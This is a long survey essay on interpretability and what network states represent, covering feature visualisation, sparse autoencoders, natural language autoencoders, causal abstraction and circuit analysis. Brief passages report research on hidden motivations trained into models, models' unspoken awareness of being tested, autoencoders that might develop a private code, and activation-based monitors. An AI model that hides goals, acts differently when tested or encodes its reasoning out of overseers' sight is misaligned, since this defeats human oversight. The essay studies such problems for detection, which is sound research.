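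An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust such settings until the images make sense. It compares this with exploratory analysis in psychology, where researchers may try many analyses but shouldn't present the best-looking result as a test of a hypothesis. Images that people tuned to be intelligible can't show that a network's units are intelligible. The essay adds that nobody has ruled out that the fine patterns play a part in how networks classify real photographs. This seems right, though researchers can still use an image to form a guess about a unit, then test the guess on photographs.

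The label "curve detector" also goes beyond what the image shows. The image shows an input that maximally activates the unit, but most pictures activate it only moderately. And "detector" suggests that the rest of the network uses the unit to find curves. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. Activation maximisation provides little evidence about the first condition and none about the second. For one well-known neuron, it produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies, depending on the starting image and settings.

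### Predicting a unit's response from images

In 2020 Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether such images help people predict what a unit will do. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But they were right 92 per cent of the time with a simple baseline, ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit.

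*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the experiment by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They again did worse with synthetic images than with natural ones. Because this experiment cost $12,000, Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a program that picks whichever new image looks most like one of the nine strong ones. Its choices matched people's fairly well in a network's early layers, scoring up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

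A program can therefore imitate the participants fairly well without any words for what the unit represents. People may also succeed with the wrong description. Someone shown nine snowy pictures might think the unit responds to snow, white ground or winter, and with any of these guesses they would pick a snowfield over a forest in July. The test could distinguish these guesses only if the new images included white sand or a green winter landscape.

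Robert Geirhos and colleagues attacked the images more directly in 2023. They built networks whose feature visualisations had nothing to do with how the units responded to normal pictures. Synthetic images look different from photographs, so a network can treat them differently. In a simplified version of the trick, a unit's activation is

a(x) = (1 − d) n(x) + d v(x),

where *d* is 0 for photographs and 1 for synthetic-looking images. If *n* responds to snow and *v* responds even more strongly to faces, the unit fires at snow in every photograph, but activation maximisation produces a face.

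They also proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. A linear unit, *a*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, illustrates what reliability requires. Among pictures of size at most *r*, the one that activates the unit most is *r* *w* / |*w*|. This picture shows the direction of *w*, and the picture and its activation together determine the unit's response to every other picture. No such formula exists for a unit in a deep network. Such a unit could agree with *v* on synthetic images and respond in any way to photographs.

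This result means that a label needs evidence from normal inputs before anyone relies on it. It doesn't show that most published visualisations are wrong, because nobody deliberately builds this trick into ordinary networks.

### What examples leave open

Using photographs doesn't solve every problem. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that all the available methods specify a concept with a limited set of examples, which never fully determines what the concept means.

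Suppose pictures come in ten kinds and a researcher has seen how a unit responds to six of them. The unit may or may not fire at each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 different sets of pictures fit the evidence. More testing will reduce this number, but even testing all ten kinds would show only the concept's extension, the collection of things it applies to. Two concepts can have the same extension and different meanings, as "snow" and "white ground" do if snow is the only white ground in the wolf classifier's pictures.

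A method called network dissection illustrates both problems. Researchers take pictures in which people have marked regions such as "airplane" or "grass", find the region where a channel (a group of units that look for the same pattern in different places) is most active, and compare the two. The score is

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region).

If the active region and the marked region each cover 100 pixels and share eight, the score is 8/192, or just over 0.04. Freiesleben notes that the threshold was 0.04, so this score would pass. Even the best published examples scored no more than about 0.3. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane".

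Räz raises two further objections. The program can choose only from concepts that people marked, so its best match may still be a poor one. This adapts van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation on a list may be false if the true one isn't on it. Letting people look at the pictures removes the fixed list, but then a person may see an airplane where the network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar point about translating an unknown language, where pointing at a thing doesn't settle which of its aspects a word refers to.

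Researchers can instead choose their own examples, as in testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They collect pictures with and without a concept, use a linear probe to find the direction that separates them, and measure how moving along that direction affects the network's output. But Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction could stand for "orange" as easily as for "basketball".

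Räz recommends checking whether different methods find the same concept, since they are unlikely to fail in the same way. This should catch errors specific to one method, such as those caused by a badly chosen regulariser, but it is less useful against errors caused by the images. If all the snow in the images is white, TCAV and feature visualisation could both lead researchers to label a unit "snow" when it responds to white ground. Räz also suggests artificial datasets with labels for intermediate concepts as well as final answers. These would work better here because researchers could include grey snow and white sand.

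Räz and Freiesleben both accept that networks learn something more general than a list of examples. Räz's evidence is that a network may use one concept for several tasks, as when a unit that responds to airplanes helps it recognise both airfields and hangars. Freiesleben's is that people can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks with little extra data. This reuse makes it likely that the network has learned something reliable, but it doesn't show that people have a word for it. Freiesleben suspects that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use.

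### Neuron descriptions in 2026

A neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and car fronts helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. Nick Cammarata, who worked on early feature visualisation, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this neuron, and that weak tools made the network's late layers look less coherent than they were. Design problems in the network also contributed. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret.

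In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigate neurons in language models and write descriptions of them. The tests of a description include simulating the neuron's activations and creating new inputs, and the paper also compares neurons with random directions. This is a great improvement on looking at one picture, because a bad description can fail these tests.

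Tigges and colleagues mention a "Colorado neuron" with a rare "Tornado mode", which raises the disjunction problem again. Adding tornadoes to the description helps a person predict the neuron's activity. But the test counts every mismatch as an error in the description, so a researcher who always makes such additions will never find a neuron that misrepresents anything.

### How language models label features

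Many researchers still look for directions instead of neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder. It turns a network's activation vector *h* into a list of non-negative strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, … and tries to rebuild *h* as a sum of learned directions *d*₁, *d*₂, …. In a common version, training reduces

| h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ |² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first part penalises bad reconstruction, and the second favours using few directions at once. For example, the activations (2, 0, 1) equal 1.25 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1.25 × (1, 0, 0), so two directions rebuild them exactly. Here "feature" means one of these learned directions.

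The formula doesn't reward directions that people can understand, so researchers have to label the directions afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads the passages where a direction is most active and writes a label for what the passages have in common. To score the label, a language model uses it to predict how active the direction will be in other text, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations, typically by their correlation. Researchers at OpenAI first automated the procedure in 2023 for neurons in the language model GPT-2, and others then applied it to sparse autoencoders.

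Applied to the wolf classifier, "snow" would get a perfect correlation of 1, because the snow unit fires exactly when there is snow. "White ground" would also get 1. "Wolf" would get

(0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8,

since the unit fires at a wolf in 45 of the 100 pictures, and would do so in 25 by chance. A score of 0.8 looks rather good for a label that ignores what the unit responds to. The researchers at OpenAI acknowledged this weakness. A high score may belong to a label for something that merely correlates with what the direction does, and that label may fail on different data.

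Scores of this kind are evidence about content if content is whatever a state carries the most information about. On a view like Millikan's or Shea's, content also depends on what the network does with the state. The scores show only when a direction is active, so researchers have to find out separately how the network uses it.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. These transformers had random weights, so they had learned nothing from text. Yet the automated scores for the autoencoders' features were similar to those for trained networks.

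Even when a network's weights are random, the same word in the same place produces the same vector every time. Suppose a network gives each word a random vector of length 1 with 1,000 entries. The vector for "Paris" has a component of 1 along its own direction, but typically only about 1/√1000, or 0.03 in size, along another word's direction, because random directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Later random layers mix the vectors but keep much of this difference. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active mostly at "Paris", and a language model can label it correctly.

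One reply is that these may be the wrong features to compare. A feature that fires at one word is easy to label, but trained networks also have features that fire at a topic or a type of mistake across many different wordings. A random network is unlikely to group those wordings together. If so, the scores are similar because they measure how easy a feature is to predict and don't reflect how much the network had to learn to have it. This reply seems right, and it suggests using random networks as a control, much as researchers use random tags to check a probe.

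The label "Paris" correctly describes what triggers the direction in the random network, but it probably means no more than that. The direction has never helped the network succeed at anything, so it represents nothing on accounts that tie content to training or success. A community could still decide to use it as a sign for Paris, as it could with almost any reliable signal. In the loosest informational sense, the direction represents Paris just as it would in a trained network.

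Even when the network is untrained, the autoencoder has learned from a large amount of text which patterns recur, so some of the structure that people find in its features comes from the text and the autoencoder. The same may be true when the network is trained. A label's high score is therefore little reason to believe that the network has learned the concept, unless we also have a comparison with an untrained network or evidence that the network uses the feature.

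### Translating activations into text

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that skips the dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector *h* where it would normally receive a word, and writes a short description *z*. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the average of

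| h − reconstruction(z) |²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a better reconstruction as its reward.

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the autoencoder's reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the fraction is 0.7. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the fraction was about 0.6 to 0.8.

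This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. To keep the descriptions in normal English, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude writes of the text leading up to each activation, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The verbalizer therefore first learns what a description should look like from Claude's summaries.

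The descriptions have been useful in practice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a game in which auditors tried to find a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method and less than 3 per cent without it. In another case, Claude had to finish a couplet, and the description at the line break mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time.

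Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains the activation correctly. They imagine a description that first lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the list is enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim could be false without affecting the reconstruction score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, the state's capital.

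This is a strong objection to the reconstruction score but a weaker one to the method as a whole. The couplet experiment tested what the description implied about the model's next line, and the result could have shown the description to be wrong. But researchers have to devise such a test for each claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is hardest for hidden goals and deception, where nobody knows the truth in advance unless researchers trained the goal or deception into the model.

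The clearest example is a model's awareness of being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations suggested such awareness 16 per cent of the time, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent for a coding benchmark and under 1 per cent for real conversations. It also changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model. Something in the activations clearly differs between tests and real use. However, Šekrst and Geld note that a state that tracked artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks would behave in the same way. A model could have the thought "this prompt looks artificial" without the thought "this is a test".

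### False descriptions and false representations

Descriptions often contain invented details. One from Anthropic mentions the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such false claims doesn't fall with training.

Researchers find these errors by comparing the description with the original text. This makes sense for the white jacket, but it assumes that the model's own state was right about the text. If a model misreads its input, an accurate description of its activations *should* include the misreading. This probably happened with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English queries in other languages. Descriptions of its activations, produced by the same method, suggested that it was treating an English speaker as Russian, though nothing in the prompt supported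 this. Although wrong about the user, the description was apparently right about the model, and it led researchers to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

A false claim about the input may be the translator's mistake or the model's. We can find out which by checking whether the model acts on the claim. A model that treats the user as Russian should do other things that suit a Russian speaker, while a model that has no state about a white jacket won't mention one when asked what the character is wearing. This is a better test for misrepresentation than label scores because it allows for the label being right and the network being wrong.

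When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims from descriptions, removing a true claim about the text harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help reconstruction by being close to the topic, and that truth helps only because true claims are usually closest. The trends were noisy, and the experiment covered only claims about the text, so it provides no direct evidence about claims such as "the model is planning a rhyme".

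Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, traces part of the confabulation problem to the training objective. With more training, descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details. The objective can also give the same reward to descriptions that fit different activations. For example, if one description fits (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally well, the best single guess at the activation is (0, 0) in both cases, and the squared error is always 1. Chen instead trains the system to model the whole range of activations that a description allows. This kept the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of false details.

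*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests descriptions on practical tasks, such as detecting whether a misleading hint influenced a model or whether the model made something up without saying so. Using activations from several layers and positions helped, and some of the changes the paper tried reduced false claims. All the scores improved early in training, but long training made some of them worse. Since the autoencoder keeps getting better at reconstruction during that time, this is good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful.

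Other researchers translate activations into single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens as a way to read out "the concepts that a model represents" at its intermediate layers. Their improved version finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, partly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readouts and filtering out spurious words. As with regularised images, cleaning makes the result easier to use, but is partly based on a judgement about what a readout should look like.

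Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers need to inspect activations directly. The company already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

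### Neurons as reasons

All these methods aim to describe in words what a state represents. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead measure how strongly a neuron counts for or against a proposition. Dark clouds are a reason to believe that it will rain and a weaker reason to believe that someone will cancel a picnic. One neuron can likewise support several propositions to different degrees, so this approach doesn't require finding a single correct label for it.

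The method starts with a set of situations, such as labelled pictures, and an initial probability *b*(*w*) for each. A neuron's reasons vector lists its activation *r*(*w*) in each situation. To find out how much the neuron supports a proposition *A*, such as "the picture contains a wolf", they first raise the probability of situations where the neuron is more active:

new P(A) = Σ_(w in A) e^r(w) b(w) / Σ_(all w) e^r(w) b(w).

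The strength of the reason is then

½ ln( new odds of A / old odds of A ).

If the 100 pictures in the wolf example are equally probable, and the snow unit's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, the odds of a wolf, which were even, become (45e + 5) to (5e + 45), or about 2.17 to 1. (The theory strictly requires the number of situations to be a power of two, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.) The unit therefore supports "wolf" with strength 0.39. It supports "snow" and "white ground" with strength 0.5 each.

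Hornischer and Leitgeb check their results by intervening on the neurons. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a digit and reversed their activations, setting each to its average minus three times its current value. For every digit except 1, this always made the network stop giving the right answer. Making the network give a particular wrong answer worked less often, about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing ten positions in the last layer turned "positive" into "negative" in 97.9 per cent of cases and "negative" into "positive" in 98.6 per cent.

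These rates are impressive for a method that needs no extra training. But the last layer is just before the output, so the positions might support "the answer is going to be 'positive'" as strongly as "the review is positive". In a model that classifies well, these two propositions are nearly always both true or both false. To separate them, researchers could use reviews that the model misclassifies, or ask it to answer with the opposite word.

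The language of reasons also changes what counts as an error. Dark clouds are a reason to expect rain even on a day that stays dry, and nobody would call the clouds false. Likewise, when the snow unit fires at a dog on snow, it gives a misleading reason to answer "wolf" but is not wrong. Hornischer and Leitgeb also offer a second reading, on which a neuron represents the proposition that is true in exactly those situations where its activation is positive. On that reading, the snow unit means "snow", or whatever else fits those 50 pictures, and it cannot misrepresent them. The method can therefore measure what a neuron is evidence for, but it does not supply a correctness condition that the neuron could fail to meet.

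## Evidence from interventions and circuit analysis

A unit's activity can be good evidence that a wolf is present even if the network never uses the unit to detect wolves. The Othello experiments edited a network's states to test whether it used them to track the squares of the board. Circuit analysis applies the same kind of test to the steps of a whole computation, which suggests that a state might get its content from its role in computing the output from the input.

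### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and save an activation. They then run it on another input, the target, but replace the corresponding activation with the saved one and let the run continue. If the output changes, that activation made a difference to it. Researchers can patch a whole layer, a single unit or a direction.

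The result of a patching experiment can depend on which run supplies the patch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. If the input is on and a researcher patches A with its "off" value, the output stays on because B is still on. If the input is off and the researcher patches A with its "on" value, the output comes on. So A looks useless in one experiment and sufficient in the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the reverse pattern for outputs that need both units, where switching off either unit has an effect but switching on only one doesn't.

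*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, points out that conclusions from patching depend on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. Two examples are that the patched parts account for every route to the output, and that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant route.

### The equality task

Patching is more informative when researchers can predict what each patch should do. This requires a high-level model, which is a simple causal account of the computation. The model is a causal abstraction of the network if the effects of interventions on it match those of the corresponding interventions on the network.

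Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain this with a task from animal psychology. Someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons so far have not. An obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables:

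B₁ = "shapes 1 and 2 are the same"

B₂ = "shapes 3 and 4 are the same"

answer = "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network by hand that does the task. Suppose that 0 stands for a circle and 1 for a square. Two units in the network's first layer compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 if the first two shapes match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. Two more units do the same for the second pair. If d₁ is the sum of the first-pair units and d₂ the sum of the second-pair units, the output is

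max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)),

which is 0 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no".

To test whether the first-pair units play the role of B₁, we can copy their activations from one run into another.

| Run | Shapes | First-pair units | Second-pair units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | circle, circle; square, square | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| Source | circle, square; square, circle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
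| Target after the swap | circle, circle; square, square | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |

The high-level model gives the same result, because setting B₁ to false while B₂ stays true changes its answer to "no". Without a swap, the network answers "yes" to both inputs, so the swapped state can't just be the source's answer. The high-level model also predicts when a swap should leave the answer unchanged, such as when the source's first pair is two squares instead of two circles.

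A swap like this, which uses a state from a real run, is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's. When there are only two possible answers, random guessing scores about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 counts as failure.

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate units. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers couldn't match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of units in a network trained on the equality task, but succeeded after rotating the activation space. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, distributed alignment search. It uses gradient descent to find a rotation for which swaps have the predicted effects, without changing the network's weights. Researchers then test the rotation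 on new swaps.

Swapping along a direction changes several units at once. Suppose two units have activations (2, 1) in the target and (0, 5) in the source, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The target scores 2 along this direction and the source scores 4. To give the target the source's score, we add 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which makes its activations (3.2, 2.6). Its score along the perpendicular direction doesn't change.

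The method found a perfect match for the equality relations, and the matching states couldn't be broken down into states for the individual shapes. This is some evidence that the matching states represent "same", because a state that stored "circle, circle" and left the comparison to later layers would be a poor candidate for representing it. In another task, judging whether one word's meaning implies another's, the matching states did break down into parts for the individual words.

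### Content from a place in the computation

Geiger and colleagues use this framework to say what internal states represent. Suppose a child does the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. In the high-level model, B₂ carries information about whether the faces have the same expression, the computation uses that information, and its value could be wrong. B₂ therefore meets Harding's three criteria for representing "these faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues suggest that whatever state of the brain or network plays the role of B₂ inherits this content.

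Their proposal explicitly assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, and doesn't try to explain how they get it. If 0 and 1 in the hand-built network stood for dark and light instead of circle and square, B₁ would mean "same brightness", but every swap would have the same result. Interventions can therefore show that a state plays the role of "same", but not what is the same. For that we still need a theory based on training, causal contact or a community's norms.

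Misrepresentation is also hard to establish. Suppose a network works with 20 shapes, which form 400 possible first pairs, and it treats one pair of different shapes as the same. We could say that its state misrepresents that pair, but a high-level model that replaces "same" with "same, or this one odd pair" would match the network perfectly, and on that model the network makes no error. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation seems to require preferring some less accurate high-level models over more accurate ones. They suggest that this preference might be justified if the larger system tends to correct the response, or if simpler models make better predictions.

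The second suggestion has some merit. If the network learns a 21st shape, there are 41 new first pairs, and "same" predicts all of them as well as the longer description does. But the longer description still predicts the odd pair correctly, so anyone who cares about that pair has a reason to prefer it.

### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers understand one family of small networks well enough to check nearly every step. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work, describes the case where the prime is 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

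Clocks work like this with 12 numbers. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because nine is at 270° and five at 150°, and their sum, 420°, is a full turn plus 60°. The network learned to do something similar. It places each number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and combines two numbers with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

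It then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others.

In practice, the network needs more than one circle. If *k* is 1, the number next to the right answer scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1 to separate them reliably. If *k* is 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. An answer that is nearly right on one circle will usually be far off on another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the transformers used between three and eight frequencies, that is, values of *k*.

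Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the network's weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies from its computation. Their account also explained grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, gets new ones right. They found that the circular mechanism grew gradually before the jump. The jump came as training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the mechanism.

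Later work showed that this isn't the only way to do the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that different training settings can produce different mechanisms, and that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for 113 numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

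The claim that an internal state represents the number *a* + *b* predicts that if a researcher turns the state through the angle for 10 on every circle, the answer will go up by 10. The formula makes the same prediction and also shows why it holds. Both descriptions are far shorter than a list of answers to all 12,769 sums, and they tie on the predictive test for content claims. The mathematics seems to provide the whole explanation, which fits Egan's view that content is a gloss. In this case the explanation also hardly needs facts about the environment, because the network's entire environment is an addition table.

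The table doesn't determine which numbers the symbols stand for; we read "5" as five because we already know what the numeral means. Suppose "5" stood for 10, "6" for 12, and every other symbol for double its usual number, going back to 0 after 112. Every line of the table would still be true, because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). The same holds for any multiplier from 1 to 112, so 112 assignments of numbers to the symbols fit the training data and the mechanism equally well.

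### Swapping Texas for California

Nobody has a formula like this for a large language model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a less exact method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a "replacement model", which approximates the original but replaces many of its neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. They then removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail.

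In one of their examples, Claude has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answers "Austin", and the graph suggests that it gets there in two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to take a shortcut at the same time.

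The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

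This is better evidence for content than a label that fits the texts where a feature is active. The California features came from a different prompt, and their label predicted their effect in a new one. Lindsey and colleagues also chose the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects.

But the capital question alone isn't enough to meet the predictive test. "These features represent Texas" and "these features lead to 'Austin' when the question is about a capital" make the same prediction, and the second description doesn't need content. Asking other questions would distinguish the two. As with the delivery robot's destinations, a list of effects would need a new entry for each question, but the content claim already predicts the answers. For example, it predicts that after the California swap, Claude will name Los Angeles as the state's largest city. If such predictions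 held for many questions, the case for content would be strong, though it would still be unclear whether the features represent the state itself or what people write about it.

When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for places other than US states, they had to activate those features more strongly to change the model's answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. So the circuit's content may be closer to "the US state in question" than to "the place in question".

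The experiments on poetry distinguish more clearly between two readings of the "rabbit" features, as representing the topic of rabbits or the planned last word. Claude seemed to plan the end of a couplet at the line break before the last line, as in the later experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse". Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and activating a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only if the researchers did it at the line break. It would be surprising for the timing to matter so much if the features merely responded to the topic of rabbits, so the planned last word is the better reading of this result.

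These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found features for planned words in about half the poems. The intervention method also guarantees some of the effects on earlier features, so some of the tests are less independent than they look. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in what Claude writes.

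### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

Distributed alignment search traditionally allows only rotations and similar linear mappings. The general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear, and without some limit on the mapping, the definition is far too easy to satisfy.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the equality task with one state for "the first pair is the same" and another for the complete answer, which it computes directly from all four shapes. It has no separate state for the second pair. But the shapes in that pair are the same exactly when the two states agree, so a researcher could treat the states' agreement as B₂ and match the circuit to the original high-level model. To set B₁ to false, the researcher would have to both change one state and replace the rule that computes the complete answer. Despite the match,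 it's hard to believe that the circuit was comparing the second pair.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, when tested with states from possible runs. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input, that every possible output can be produced by some state at each layer, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps.

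In the proof, a mapping can work out the input from the network's state if every input leaves a different state. It can then calculate the algorithm's variables, which look as if they were already in the network. After a swap, it can choose a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping itself therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and a large non-linear probe can mislead researchers in the same way.

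Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings. On the equality task, these reached over 80 per cent accuracy for networks with random weights. They then tested language models on sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Their algorithm checks which of two orders the names come in and uses that to pick the right one. For models with random weights, which can't do the task, the best mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy. One model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings did well only as the model learned the task.

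This suggests using only linear mappings, and Geiger and colleagues say that no one has found a variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear mapping. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the restriction has no formal justification. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Testing on new inputs is a more principled safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the mapping is contorted, because the mapping still lets someone control the network. But they say that not every such claim explains much. A child who really compares two pairs by the method in the high-level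 model should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down, once they can tell the two directions apart. A contorted mapping gives no reason to expect this kind of generalisation.

This reply also seems right for content, since a claim about content should predict new cases too. Geiger and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the mappings in the proof were strikingly hard to learn. They are right about one algorithm, which copied the first shape and whose accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but the other mappings were often nearly perfect.

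### Rival circuits for the same behaviour

Simple mappings don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks so they could try a huge number of explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two methods have different intermediate steps.

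In a network with two hidden layers of three units each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they found 535.8 ways to interpret the units of each circuit as logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

A single unit can have several interpretations, depending on which activations we count as "true". Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, A and B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "A or B" if activations above 0.5 count as true, and "A and B" if only those above 1.5 do. If a unit gets its content from its role in the high-level model, then its content depends on which model we choose.

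The problem got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, presumably because less of the network was left unused, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce them further. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

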